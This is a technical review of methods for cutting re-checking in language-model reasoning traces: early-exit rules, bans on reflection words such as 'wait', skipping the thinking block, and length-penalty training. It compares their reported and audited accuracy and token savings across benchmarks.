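| Method | Maths and science: gpt-oss-20b / Qwen3.5-4B | Code: gpt-oss-20b / Qwen3.5-4B | Factuality: gpt-oss-20b / Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
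| Full trace | 82.4 / 80.2 | 51.0 / 42.4 | 61.1 / 56.9 |
| No trace | 38.1 / 46.9 | 38.5 / 25.4 | 53.6 / 52.4 |
| Statistical Early Exit | 82.4 / 80.2 | 51.4 / 42.6 | 60.9 / 57.3 |
| PUMA | 79.9 / 65.1 | – | 60.5 / 51.7 |
| DEER | 77.3 / 68.6 | 52.8 / 37.0 | 59.4 / 46.5 |
| Answer Convergence | 74.1 / 65.6 | – | 60.9 / 53.3 |
| Dynasor-CoT | 70.9 / 51.9 | – | 61.0 / 51.0 |
| DTSR-1 (a variant of DTSR) | 70.4 / 52.9 | 46.4 / 29.0 | 60.0 / 49.0 |
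| TERMINATOR | 45.0 / 57.2 | 41.0 / 37.4 | 54.9 / 53.1 |

Statistical Early Exit, which monitors how often signs of uncertainty appear in the text, kept almost all the accuracy but saved few tokens. The other methods lost more accuracy than most of their developers had reported. In mathematics and science, DEER lost 5.1 points on gpt-oss-20b, 11.6 on Qwen3.5-4B, and between 3.1 and 8.1 on the other three models.

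Nguyen and colleagues combine accuracy and token use in one score, TITE, which compares each method with *oracle stopping*. The oracle uses the correct answer to pick the smallest of twelve token budgets at which the model gets the question right. They set 1,000 accuracy targets, spaced evenly from the model's accuracy without a trace up to the oracle's accuracy. For each target, they divide the token limit per question that the oracle needs by the limit that the method needs. TITE is the average of these ratios, each capped at one and set to zero if the method never reaches the target.

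No method scored above 0.468 in any domain. On gpt-oss-20b in mathematics and science, DEER scored higher than Statistical Early Exit (0.381 versus 0.191) because it reached most of its correct answers with far fewer tokens.

These scores understate the methods somewhat, because the oracle also benefits from luck. On a yes-or-no question, a model that is guessing will probably be right at one of the twelve budgets, and the oracle will pick that one. On the factuality benchmarks, the oracle scored 73.0% with R1-Qwen3-8B, against 54.0% for the full trace. A real stopping rule probably could not close that gap.

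Nguyen and colleagues also found that, for most methods, exits failed most often because they stopped the model before it had reached a reliable answer. They read 12 of these traces, and in eight the correct result first appeared near the point where stopping early had failed. Most of the audit's losses therefore seem to come from interrupted solutions, and they are weak evidence that checking after an answer is valuable.

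### Code and factual questions

On LiveCodeBench, the audit's code benchmark, DEER's results ranged from a gain of 1.8 points on gpt-oss-20b to a loss of 8.5 points on Qwen3.5-9B. DTSR-1 lowered Qwen3.5-9B's score from 53.0% to 34.2%, slightly below the 35.6% the model scored with no trace.

A program is hard to judge from its opening. The audit's probes for code stopped after 100 tokens, and early tokens are often import statements and function headers, which a model can predict confidently before it has solved the problem. In one example from Nguyen and colleagues, the first 20 tokens of two draft solutions contained only imports and headers. In such cases, DEER's confidence test measures how standard the opening is and gives little evidence of whether the algorithm works.

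The factuality results combine TruthfulQA with HaluEval, a set of yes-or-no questions that test for hallucination. Full traces helped much less here, adding 3.4 to 7.5 points over answering directly, so an early exit had less accuracy to lose. With three of the models, DEER stayed within two points of the full trace or beat it.

But with Qwen3.5-4B, DEER scored 46.5%, below the 52.4% for answering directly without a trace, and it used more tokens. One possible reason is that a trace on a TruthfulQA question may bring up the popular misconception before rejecting it. A cut between the two would leave the model with an argument for the wrong answer. The audit's averages aren't enough to confirm this.

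A rule tuned on one kind of question may also stop too early on another. Dong, Qin and Shah (2026), in *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, measured this on four models from the Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families. They call a question *lost* if the model gets it right with the full trace but wrong with the early exit. One example asks for a person's age in ten years. Qwen3-32B's trial answer was 112 after 256 tokens, 119 after 384, and the correct 109 from 512 onward, so a rule that stops at 256 tokens loses this question.

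Dong and colleagues chose stopping rules with a statistical test that limits losses to 5% of questions, provided later questions resemble those used for tuning. On mathematics with the Qwen3 models, the learned rules that passed the test lowered accuracy by 2.4 to 2.9 points. When they applied rules tuned on one benchmark to another, losses exceeded 5% in 18 of 44 pairs. Retuning on the new benchmark brought every pair back under the limit.

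They also compared the learned rules with a fixed token budget for every question, held to the same limit on losses. Over all their settings, the fixed budgets saved 20.5% of the tokens and the learned rules saved 22.7%. A fixed budget doesn't depend on whether an answer has appeared, yet it saved about a fifth of the tokens at a small loss, so a method's savings alone don't show that it detects idle checks.

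### Why the methods' inventors report smaller losses

Yang and colleagues reported that DEER raised accuracy by 0.3 to 5.0% on average across 11 models, but in the audit it lowered accuracy in mathematics and science on all five models. Several differences between the tests, including their stopping rules, could contribute to this discrepancy.

| Method | Condition for stopping in the original | Condition in the audit |
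|---|---|---|
| DTSR | A score of 100 out of 100, given in a separate prompt | A score of 80, given inside the trace |
| PUMA | Confidence above 0.98, which may fall by 0.03 at the second trial | Confidence above 0.90, which may fall by 0.05 |
| DEER on Qwen3 models | Confidence above 0.95, and the model writes the end-of-thinking marker after the trial answer | Confidence above 0.95 |

All three changes make it easier to stop. Nguyen and colleagues moved DTSR's question into the trace so that the model could reuse its stored computations. Xiang and colleagues, who invented DTSR, tested this variant and found it less accurate even with strict thresholds. With Qwen3-14B on MATH-500, the original scored 95.0%, and the variant scored 94.2% at a threshold of 100 and 93.8% at 95. Xiang and colleagues also found that low thresholds cut accuracy sharply in the original method. The audit's poor results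 for DTSR-1 are therefore little evidence against DTSR.

Yang and colleagues give the extra condition for DEER in the instructions for their *DEER* code (2025), where they warn that Qwen3 models tend to be over-confident in their trial answers. Xiang and colleagues tried DEER on MATH-500 without the condition and got lower accuracy than with it. The audit's list of settings gives only the confidence threshold for DEER, and its two largest DEER losses in mathematics and science were on the Qwen3.5 models. If Qwen3.5 models are also over-confident, that may explain much of those two losses. It less obviously explains the losses of 3 to 5 points on the other models.

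Nguyen and colleagues also changed TERMINATOR, retraining its detector for each model on mathematics problems. Its results on code and factuality therefore also depend on how well the detector transfers to subjects it wasn't trained on. The retrained version scored 45.0% on gpt-oss-20b in mathematics and science, which suggests that it often stopped far too early even on subjects closer to its training data.

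The audit also limited trial answers to 20 tokens on tasks other than code, which may cut off a long mathematical expression. It limited replies to 2,048 tokens, which can matter when a model keeps reasoning after the end-of-thinking marker.

Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, found that some models often keep reasoning after the end-of-thinking marker is inserted. After DEER inserted the marker, 40% of QwQ-32B's replies on MATH-500 and 20% of R1-Distill-14B's later produced another one, usually after more reasoning. In the affected R1-Distill-14B replies, the text before the new marker had a median length of 836 tokens on MATH-500 and 4,674 on AIME. A limit of 2,048 tokens would have cut off more than half of those AIME replies before the model finished reasoning.

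Nguyen and colleagues found signs of continued reasoning in nearly half of Qwen3.5-4B's replies after early exits, and in almost none of gpt-oss-20b's. Qwen3.5-4B also lost more accuracy, so some of its loss may be due to the reply limit.

Length limits can also distort the original tests in the opposite direction. If a limit cuts off many full traces before they reach an answer, early exit gets credit for questions the model would have answered with more tokens. The first version of Yang and colleagues' paper, from April 2025, reports that R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 26.7% on AIME 2024 with full traces and 33.3% with DEER. Kang and colleagues measured 52.1% for the same model on the same problems, with traces averaging about 8,400 tokens, compared with 3,787 in Yang and colleagues' test. A tight token limit probably explains the difference. If so, DEER's gain in that test is a poor measure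 of how much the removed text contributed to accuracy.

Xiang and colleagues varied the token limit on MATH-500 from 2,000 to 16,000. DTSR was more accurate than the full traces at every limit except 16,000, where the advantage disappeared. The audit's limit of 32,768 gives a fairer baseline because the model has more tokens to finish.

Newer models and harder tasks could also be part of the explanation. Three of the audit's five models, Gemma 4 E4B and the two Qwen3.5 models, date from 2026, and a threshold chosen for older models, such as DEER's, may not suit them. Yang and colleagues' first results on code, a gain of 2.1 points with 64.9% fewer tokens, came from HumanEval and BigCodeBench. HumanEval covers only basic algorithms, while LiveCodeBench requires solving contest problems. But difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because the audit's average for mathematics and science includes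 GSM8K and MATH-500, which Yang and colleagues also used.

Because so many conditions changed at once, we can't tell from the audit how much each contributed. Other tests of DEER help narrow the range. When Xiang and colleagues ran it on Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, it lost 2.6, 1.4 and 1.6 points of accuracy. They were promoting a rival method, but they describe the extra condition for Qwen3 as part of DEER's original setup. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* tested a DEER variant on competition mathematics and found settings that met every safety limit fixed in advance, including on two models not used for tuning. None of the 3,520 agreement rules in the same study met any of those limits.

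A reasonable estimate is therefore that DEER, used as intended on models of this size, loses about two to five points of accuracy in mathematics and science. This lies between the reported gains, which are probably too favourable, and the double-digit loss on Qwen3.5-4B, which is probably too pessimistic.

### Larger models

Most of this evidence comes from small and mid-sized models with downloadable weights. Kang and colleagues cut the traces of an 8-billion-parameter model. The largest model in the audit had 20 billion parameters, and the largest models tested by Xiang and colleagues and by Dong and colleagues had 32 billion. Early exit requires access to the trace while the model is writing it, and companies often withhold that access for their largest models.

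The few tests on larger models are encouraging but limited. Wang and colleagues used a small local model to decide when to stop Claude 3.7, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model to decide when to stop a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They present these tests as demonstrations that the approach is feasible. Both of the larger models are now well behind the best available.

In Kang and colleagues' uncut traces, DeepSeek-R1-0528, by far the largest of their eight models, gained the least accuracy from reflection on average. It gained 0.4 points on each AIME exam, but 3.2 on MATH-500 and 4.2 on OlympiadBench. A large model might therefore lose little accuracy on AIME, and noticeably more elsewhere, if its trace were cut exactly at the first answer. Kang and colleagues did not cut this model's traces, so the loss with a real detector is unknown.

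## Does suppressing reflection words or the thinking block remove the checking?

An early exit leaves the first part of a trace unchanged and removes the rest. Two other kinds of method intervene before the model has any answer. *Reflection suppression* lets the model reason to the end, but makes it less likely to write words such as "wait" that often open a re-check. Other methods skip the thinking block, the space between the two thinking markers where the trace would go, so the model starts its reply at once. Both can shorten the output a lot, sometimes with little loss of accuracy. But a model can check its work without writing "wait", and can do it after the end-of-thinking marker, so these results don't show that the missing text was needless checking.

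### How a word ban works

Before choosing each token, a language model gives every token $i$ in its vocabulary a score $z_i$, called a *logit*. The probability of choosing that token is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

A *logit penalty* subtracts a number $\lambda$ from the scores of certain tokens before this calculation. A small penalty makes those tokens rarer, and a very large one effectively bans them. The other tokens gain the freed probability in proportion to their original probabilities.

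Suppose the model has just written its first 408 in the problem about the baker's rolls, and the next token is "Wait" with probability 0.70, "Let" with 0.15, "So" with 0.10 and the end-of-thinking marker with 0.05. Subtracting 2 from the logit of "Wait" lowers its probability to 0.24. Banning "Wait" raises "Let" to 0.50, "So" to 0.33 and the marker to 0.17, which makes the trace more than three times as likely to end here. But "Let" is now the most likely next token, and it could easily begin another check, such as "Let me confirm that".

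### NoWait

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) introduced NoWait, a ban of this kind, in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*. They ran QwQ-32B 32 times on AIME 2025 and picked out frequent words to suppress. The 17 words on their list are words for checking ("verify", "check", "double-check" and "again"), interjections ("wait", "hmm", "oh" and "ah"), words for alternatives ("another", "other", "alternative" and "alternatively"), and the common words "but", "however", "maybe", "now" and "any".

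For each model they tested, the researchers then used a program to find every token in the vocabulary that contains one of these words, including variants of "wait" such as "Wait" and "WAIT". The search also matched unrelated words, such as "Ohio" for "oh", so they removed unreasonable matches by hand.

Only a few of the 17 words that NoWait suppresses have much to do with checking. A model may use "but" to state a condition, "another" to introduce a second root of an equation, and "any" to say that something holds for any integer. NoWait therefore suppresses a lot of ordinary reasoning along with the re-checks.

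Banning reflection words can also change the solution itself, because the trace may diverge at the first banned word, long before the first candidate answer. Nguyen and colleagues left NoWait out of their audit because no one can tell from a stored trace what the model would have written under a ban.

The table shows how NoWait changed accuracy, in percentage points. Each figure for AIME comes from five runs of 30 questions.

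| Model | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA-Diamond | Tokens saved on AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | +4.3 | −2.0 | +1.3 | – | 31% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | +6.0 | −0.7 | +3.3 | – | 23% |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.8 | +2.0 | −2.2 | −6.1 | 14% |
| Qwen3-14B | −0.8 | −5.3 | −16.7 | −4.8 | 18% |
| Qwen3-8B | −3.0 | −4.7 | −14.6 | −5.4 | 15% |
| Qwen3-4B | +1.8 | −4.7 | −13.3 | +22.7 | 32% |
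| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B | +0.5 | −8.7 | −11.3 | −11.3 | 38% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | −1.0 | −8.0 | −8.7 | −8.2 | 40% |

The first three models account for the paper's main claim, that NoWait shortens traces without harming accuracy. Their changes on AIME are at most five answers out of 150, so chance could explain them. The other five models lost between 9 and 17 points on AIME 2025. (The gain of 22.7 points for Qwen3-4B on GPQA-Diamond is probably an error, because it would put the smallest model in the table above Qwen3-32B.)

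Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to training. The first three models learned to reason through reinforcement learning, while the others learned mainly by imitating the traces of larger models, and may depend more on the exact words in those traces. Size could also matter, since most of the models trained by imitation are smaller, though Phi-4-reasoning-plus is about as large as Qwen3-14B and lost almost nothing.

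The baseline for Qwen3-32B may be too low. Without the ban, it scored 66.7% on AIME 2025, below the 70.0% of Qwen3-4B and the 78.0% of Qwen3-14B, though larger models in a family normally score higher. If the baseline is too low, the ban lowered its score by more than the measured 2.2 points.

Both vision models that the researchers tested also lost accuracy on all four sets of questions about images. The losses ranged from 0.1 to 7.3 points, and the largest came with a 60% cut in tokens.

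### Traces that ran out of room

A tight token limit can make a word ban or an early exit look better than it is. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?*, banned eight expressions ("wait", "hmm", "hold on", "alternatively", "maybe", "however", "but" and "okay") in R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. They report that average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks went from 43.9% to 44.0% with 30.6% fewer tokens. But the six scores they list average 41.5% without the ban and 40.9% with it, a small loss.

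But the test limited each response to 8,192 tokens. On AIME 2024, responses without the ban averaged 7,410 tokens, so many must have hit the limit. The researchers also examined why responses failed and found that the ban reduced failures due to excessive reflection and truncation from 86% to 37%.

If those percentages are shares of the wrong answers on MATH-500, where accuracy fell from 79.2% to 77.7%, then failures from overlong traces fell from about 18% of all questions to 8%, while other failures rose from about 3% to 14%. On this reading, the ban let many more traces finish, but the number that finished with a wrong answer rose by about as much. The score would have barely changed because a benefit that exists only under a tight length limit roughly offset a harm that the limit hides.

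Tests with a higher token limit support this interpretation. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*, ran the same 1.5-billion-parameter model with a limit of 32,000 tokens. It scored 31.7% on AIME 2024, compared with 21.8% in the test by Ding and colleagues, and its responses averaged 16,416 tokens. When they blocked "wait", "alternatively" and "but" in all but the most confident cases, the score fell by 7.1 points. Under the tighter limit, the ban on eight expressions had lowered the score by only 1.7 points.

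Ding and colleagues offer a plausible account of how some re-checks arise without real doubt. When they inserted a "wait" into each of 100 responses that contained none, the probability of another "wait" over the next 20 tokens rose about a hundredfold. In the responses where the word was most frequent, the model gave it an average probability of 0.88 where it appeared. An earlier "wait" may therefore partly cause a later one, and a model can get stuck in a loop of re-checks.

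Wrong responses also contained twice as many of these words as correct ones. This is weaker evidence that the words do harm, because hard questions lead to both more reflection and more errors.

### Blocking only the hesitant "wait"

Liu and colleagues tried to separate useful reflection from needless reflection by how confident the model is when it begins reflecting. They had another language model pick out *self-affirmation reflections*, in which the reasoning model reviews earlier work and agrees with it. These resemble what Kang and colleagues call confirmatory reflection, but they can affirm an intermediate step as well as an answer. The automatic labels were right 80.6% of the time on 20 problems that the researchers labelled by hand.

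The model tended to give a lower probability to the first words of self-affirmation reflections. When the researchers had it continue several times from these points, it sometimes re-checked and sometimes went on with the solution. From the start of other reflections, it nearly always re-checked. Their method therefore blocks "wait" only when the word's probability is below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.3, it would block a "wait" whose probability is 0.2 and allow one whose probability is 0.7.

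The paper concludes that a threshold of up to 0.3 removes self-affirmation while barely affecting other reflection. The main savings it reports come from much higher thresholds, as this table of averages over four mathematics benchmarks shows.

| Model | Threshold 0.3: accuracy change / tokens saved | Headline threshold | Accuracy change / tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | +0.3 / 6.5% | 0.9 | −0.7 / 18.7% |
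| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | +1.5 / 4.7% | 0.7 | +0.7 / 14.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | +0.7 / 0.6% | 0.7 | 0.0 / 11.1% |
| QwQ-32B | 0.0 / 2.6% | 0.7 | −0.1 / 9.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.2 / 2.7% | 0.9 | −0.6 / 8.4% |

At a threshold of 0.3, the method appears safe but saves little. At 0.7 or 0.9, it blocks most uses of "wait", including many that open other kinds of reflection, and accuracy still holds up fairly well. One reported reason is that the model can start a necessary re-check with a different word.

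The contrast with NoWait on GPQA-Diamond suggests that banning ordinary words lowers accuracy. Qwen3-32B stayed within about one point of its baseline at every threshold, while NoWait lowered its score by 6.1 points. However, NoWait also saved more tokens (15%, compared with at most 6%).

### Skipping the thinking block

*Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2025) introduces NoThinking, a method that goes further than banning words by filling the thinking block in advance with the sentence "Okay, I think I have finished thinking." The model then continues from the end-of-thinking marker, as if it had already reasoned.

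With NoThinking, which skips the thinking block, a model still works through the problem in its reply. One example asks for the product of two numbers defined by a pair of logarithmic equations. With its thinking block, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B used 6,099 tokens. It reached the answer 25 early on, began to doubt it when a trial with both numbers equal to 5 failed, and then confirmed it by numerical approximation and a second derivation. With NoThinking, it used 373 tokens.

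Across seven benchmarks in mathematics, programming and formal proof, NoThinking used between 2.0 and 5.1 times fewer tokens. On the two benchmarks of formal proof, a single attempt was about as accurate as with full thinking. On the other five, single attempts were less accurate, and the gap narrowed when the model was allowed several attempts. Ma and colleagues measure this with *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If the model makes $n$ attempts at a question and $c$ are correct, then

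$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

Pass@$k$ is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts drawn at random is correct. If 16 of 64 attempts are correct, pass@1 is 25% and pass@4 is 69%. At the largest $k$ tested, NoThinking caught up with full thinking on every benchmark.

But someone who needs one answer still has to choose among the attempts. On AIME 2024, with up to 3,500 tokens per attempt, at least one NoThinking attempt was correct for 77.3% of the questions. The best selection method, a vote weighted by the model's confidence, chose a correct answer for only 50.0%.

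Parallel attempts save time. On OlympiadBench, NoThinking with such a vote scored 55.8%, against 54.1% for a single full trace, and produced an answer in about a ninth of the time. Formal proofs need no vote because a program called Lean can test every attempt directly. Both methods replace the model's own re-checks with a different check. The vote relies on agreement between separate attempts, much as the detour through 25 did in the rolls example. NoThinking's success with many attempts is therefore poor evidence that checking is unnecessary.

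Token limits also affect some of these results. When Ma and colleagues limited both methods to about 700 tokens on AMC 2023, NoThinking scored 51.3% and ordinary thinking scored 28.9%. At that length, most ordinary thinking traces are cut off before they finish. With around 3,500 tokens, ordinary thinking was more accurate on single attempts.

### Which problems need a trace

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptThink*, compared R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with normal thinking and with a completely empty thinking block at each of the five difficulty levels of MATH-500. They sampled 16 responses per problem in each mode and allowed 16,000 tokens. Accuracy was about the same in both modes on levels 1 to 3, and slightly higher without thinking on level 1. Thinking made a clear difference only on the harder problems.

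How difficult a problem is depends on the model, however. With an empty thinking block, the 1.5-billion-parameter version's accuracy fell from 79.0% to 69.8% even on GSM8K's grade-school problems. On AIME 2024, it fell from 29.4% to 14.0%.

AdaptThink trains a model to choose between the modes. For each problem, the researchers first measure the original model's average success rate $\bar{R}_{\text{ref}}$. During training, half of the attempts start with an empty block, and attempt $y$ at problem $x$ receives the signal

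$$A(x,y) = \delta \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{empty block}] + R(x,y) - \bar{R}_{\text{ref}}(x)$$

where $R$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The bonus $\delta$ sets the price of thinking. If $\delta$ is 0.05, training favours the empty block on problems where skipping the trace lowers the success rate by less than five points, and favours thinking where the loss is larger.

After this training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses on GSM8K, MATH-500 and AIME 2024 were 53% shorter on average, and accuracy was 2.4 points higher. The model had also been trained on about 40,000 mathematics problems with a reward for correct answers, which probably accounts for part of the gain.

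These results have the same limitation as NoThinking as evidence about checking. An empty thinking block removes both the search for a solution and any checks on it, so if the model then fails a hard problem, the cause could be the loss of either one. The model has less need for both on the easy problems it solves.

### Checks that move elsewhere

The sample traces that Wang and colleagues publish show that a model can still check its work when reflection words are suppressed. In one problem, the task is to find the sum of two positive numbers $x$ and $y$ from two equations. Under NoWait, Qwen3-32B reaches 36, writes "Hold on", and substitutes its values back into both equations. It then writes "BUT hold on" and looks for a missing case. Finally, under the label "ALTERNATIVE APPROACH", it solves the problem by another method and gets 36 again. The trace is much shorter than the original,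 which derives essentially the same algebra five times, but it still includes the substitution and the second method.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that NoWait doesn't forbid reflection. They argue that it makes the model reflect only when it has more reason to. That fits this example. But if a model keeps its best checks and drops the repeats, stable accuracy under NoWait is evidence only that the repeats were unnecessary.

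In another sample, a vision model answers a question about whether a pendulum's energy changes. It writes some of the banned words in other languages, putting the Chinese for "any" and "another" and the Spanish for "other" in the middle of English sentences. None of these words has anything to do with checking, so the ban is clearly interfering with plain description. In the original trace, the model argues from the conservation of energy and weighs the five options. In the NoWait trace, it describes the video at length but never explains why the energy should stay the same. Both answers are counted as correct, although the second has hardly any reasoning to support it.

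Models can also reason in the reply itself. When Wang and colleagues tried NoThinking on QwQ-32B, the model still used an average of 8,167 tokens per question on AIME 2025, with a limit of 10,000. Qwen3-32B, which its developers had trained to answer without thinking, used 2,165. QwQ-32B scored 40.0% and Qwen3-32B scored 20.0%, although both had scored 66.7% with full traces. Much of QwQ-32B's remaining accuracy may therefore come from reasoning in the reply. Ma and colleagues likewise found that removing the thinking block barely reduced token use on LiveCodeBench.

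Models can also resume thinking after an early exit, as Koh and colleagues found with DEER. Nguyen and colleagues measured how often this happens by searching replies for a new thinking marker or a word such as "wait", "hmm" or "actually". The rate depended heavily on the model and on where the trace had stopped.

| Model | Replies with signs of continued reasoning |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | Nearly 50% after early exits, still substantial later, and rising again near the end of the trace |
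| Qwen3.5-9B | Considerable after early exits, then generally falling |
| R1-Qwen3-8B | A sharp peak after the earliest exits, then a rapid fall |
| Gemma 4 E4B | About 20% after early exits, close to zero later |
| gpt-oss-20b | Almost none at any point |

Searching for words can produce both false positives and false negatives. "Actually" can appear in a reply that contains no further reasoning, while the search would miss a check such as "Substituting back gives 145, as required". The near-zero rate for gpt-oss-20b could mean that the model stopped checking, or it could be partly because the model checks in other words.

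At least for Qwen3.5-4B, accuracy may hold steady after thinking is cut because the model checks its answer in the reply instead. Counting the reply's tokens helps to detect this.

### Effort settings

Many models now have an *effort setting*, which lets users choose how much the model reasons, often from levels such as low, medium and high. Nguyen and colleagues, for example, ran gpt-oss-20b at high effort. Developers often publish scores at several levels, and comparing them may look like a simple way to measure the value of checking in models whose traces outsiders can't cut.

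However, a higher setting changes the total amount of reasoning. The model may try more approaches, work through more cases and carry out longer calculations before its first candidate answer, and also check that answer more often. If accuracy rises by ten points between low and high effort, better first answers could account for the whole gain. If accuracy doesn't rise, extra checks may have corrected some answers while longer solutions introduced new errors. To isolate the effect of the checks, a researcher would have to hold the first answer fixed and vary only what follows it, which requires access to the trace.

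## Can models be trained to leave out needless re-checks?

Early exit and word bans leave the model unchanged. Developers can also train a model to write shorter traces, usually by adding a *length penalty* to the reward in RLVR. The trained model needs no probes or stopping rule. In the best-controlled comparisons, it uses at least a third fewer tokens than one trained without the penalty, at about the same accuracy. It is harder to tell whether the missing text was needless checking, because the training also changes how well the model solves problems in the first place.

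### What a length penalty teaches

Suppose a model makes four attempts at the question about the baker's 408 rolls, with the invented lengths below. Plain RLVR gives each correct attempt a reward of 1 and the wrong one 0. A simple length penalty then subtracts a fixed amount per token from the reward of each correct attempt. The last three columns show the resulting push, calculated with the formula that DeepSeek's researchers used for R1-Zero: the reward minus the group's mean, divided by its standard deviation. (The training algorithm is called GRPO, for group relative policy optimization.)

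| Attempt | Tokens | No penalty | 0.001 per token | 0.005 per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at the first 408 | 110 | +0.58 | +0.81 | +1.29 |
| Adds the recomputation | 180 | +0.58 | +0.61 | +0.26 |
| Adds both checks and closing remarks | 300 | +0.58 | +0.28 | −1.51 |
| Stops at a wrong 398 | 100 | −1.73 | −1.70 | −0.04 |

Without a penalty, training makes all three correct attempts more likely by the same amount. With a penalty of 0.001 per token, all three still become more likely, but the increase is about three times as large for the shortest as for the longest. At 0.005 per token, the reward for the fully checked, 300-token correct attempt falls to −0.5, below the wrong attempt's 0. Training then makes that correct attempt less likely and barely changes the likelihood of the wrong one.

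When a model always gets a question right, training with a length penalty can only teach it to be brief on that question. If the fourth attempt had also been correct, at 210 tokens, plain RLVR would give all four attempts a push of zero, because their rewards would be equal. With a penalty, their rewards differ only because of length, and dividing by the standard deviation magnifies the differences. The pushes become +1.32, +0.29, −0.15 and −1.47, from shortest to longest, and they would be the same if the penalty per token were a hundred times smaller.

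Every token in an attempt gets the same training signal, so the penalty weakens the signal for the multiplication in the 300-token attempt as much as for the closing remarks. Only comparing many attempts can show which text the model can safely drop.

### Sparing wrong answers and hard questions

Most designs apply the length penalty only to correct attempts. If it also applied to wrong ones, training would most strongly reinforce the shortest attempt on any question the model always gets wrong, and the model could learn to give up quickly on hard questions.

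In *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization*, Tan, Gao and colleagues (2025) give a reward of −1 to attempts that exceed the length limit. They found that a wrong attempt could get a positive advantage, which trains the model to make it more likely, just because others in its group had run too long. A long correct attempt could get a negative advantage, which makes it less likely. Their method, DEPO, clips the advantages so that correct attempts always get a positive one and wrong attempts never do.

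A flat price per token also falls hardest on difficult questions, where a correct solution may need a long trace. DEPO therefore scales the penalty by how many attempts succeed. For a correct attempt of length $L$, it adds to the reward

$$R_{\text{length}} = -\alpha\,(1-e^{-\alpha\delta})\cdot\frac{L-\text{mean}(L_{\text{correct}})}{\text{std}(L_{\text{correct}})}$$

where $\delta$ is the number of correct attempts in the group and $\alpha$ is 0.2. The factor in brackets is 0.33 when two of eight attempts are correct and 0.80 when all eight are. GRPO-λ, another method, applies a length penalty only to the questions with the highest share of correct attempts. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains the reason for this caution: under a length penalty, accuracy can collapse abruptly early in training as the responses get shorter.

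### Target lengths and token limits

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, train a model to follow a length given in the prompt, such as "Think for 2000 tokens". If the target is $n^*$ and the model writes $n$ tokens, the reward for their first version, L1-Exact, is

$$r = \mathbf{1}[\text{correct}] - \alpha\,|n^* - n|$$

With $\alpha = 0.0003$, missing the target by 1,000 tokens costs 0.3 in either direction. A model that finishes early therefore gets a higher reward if it pads the trace. The second version, L1-Max, treats the target as a ceiling:

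$$r = \mathbf{1}[\text{correct}]\cdot\text{clip}\big(\alpha(n^*-n)+0.5,\;0,\;1\big)$$

A correct answer exactly at the ceiling earns 0.5, a shorter one earns more, and one slightly over the ceiling still earns more than a wrong answer. At least one larger project has since used both rewards. *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes about 300 training steps with the first and then about 100 with the second.

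*ThinkPrune* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses an even simpler rule. The program cuts off each attempt after a fixed number of tokens and gives it 1 if a correct answer appears before the cut and 0 otherwise. Training ran in three rounds, with limits of 4,000, 3,000 and then 2,000 tokens. The table gives averages over four mathematics benchmarks, tested with a limit of 32,768 tokens.

| Model | Trained with RL before? | Accuracy before / after (%) | Tokens before / after |
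|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | No | 56.8 / 57.4 | 10,355 / 3,574 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | Yes | 65.7 / 63.2 | 5,914 / 3,370 |
| QwQ-32B | Yes | 85.6 / 82.4 | 8,763 / 4,494 |

DeepScaleR-1.5B was made by training the model in the first row further with reinforcement learning. Only the model that had never had such training shows no apparent loss in performance from the shortening. This is probably because its first reinforcement learning on mathematics also improved it, which offset what it lost from the token limit. The other two models had already made most of those gains, so their losses are visible.

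### Lengths relative to other attempts

Luo, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *O1-Pruner*, measure each attempt against the original model. They first sample several answers per question from that model and record their average length $\bar{L}_{\text{ref}}$ and accuracy $\bar{A}_{\text{ref}}$. An attempt of length $L$ then gets

$$R = \frac{\bar{L}_{\text{ref}}}{L} - 1 + \lambda\,(A - \bar{A}_{\text{ref}})$$

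where $A$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the original model averages 200 tokens, an attempt of 100 tokens gains 1 from the first part and one of 400 loses 0.5. The second part adjusts for difficulty. A correct answer earns $0.9\lambda$ on a question that the original model gets right 10% of the time, but only $0.1\lambda$ on one that it gets right 90% of the time. A short wrong answer still collects the length bonus, so $\lambda$ has to be large enough to outweigh it.

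Luo and colleagues report that QwQ-32B-Preview used 35% fewer tokens on three mathematics benchmarks, while its average accuracy rose from 88.2% to 89.3%. A later reimplementation on two R1-Distill models reduced token use by only 6 to 7%.

Moonshot AI trained its Kimi k1.5 model with a penalty that scores each response's length relative to the others in its group. In *Step-GRPO*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this penalty on Qwen3-8B. Average length fell to 53% of the original, but accuracy also fell, from 79.9% to 78.4%. GRPO without the penalty raised accuracy to 80.9%. During training with the penalty, accuracy on their validation questions fell from about 82% to 74% as the traces got shorter.

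### Rewarding correct early exits

Training can also use early exits as examples. S-GRPO does this by giving later exits smaller rewards. Step-GRPO, by Chen, Wang and colleagues, runs a version of DEER during training, so some attempts end at a confident trial answer. The groups of attempts therefore include short ones the model might not have produced by itself.

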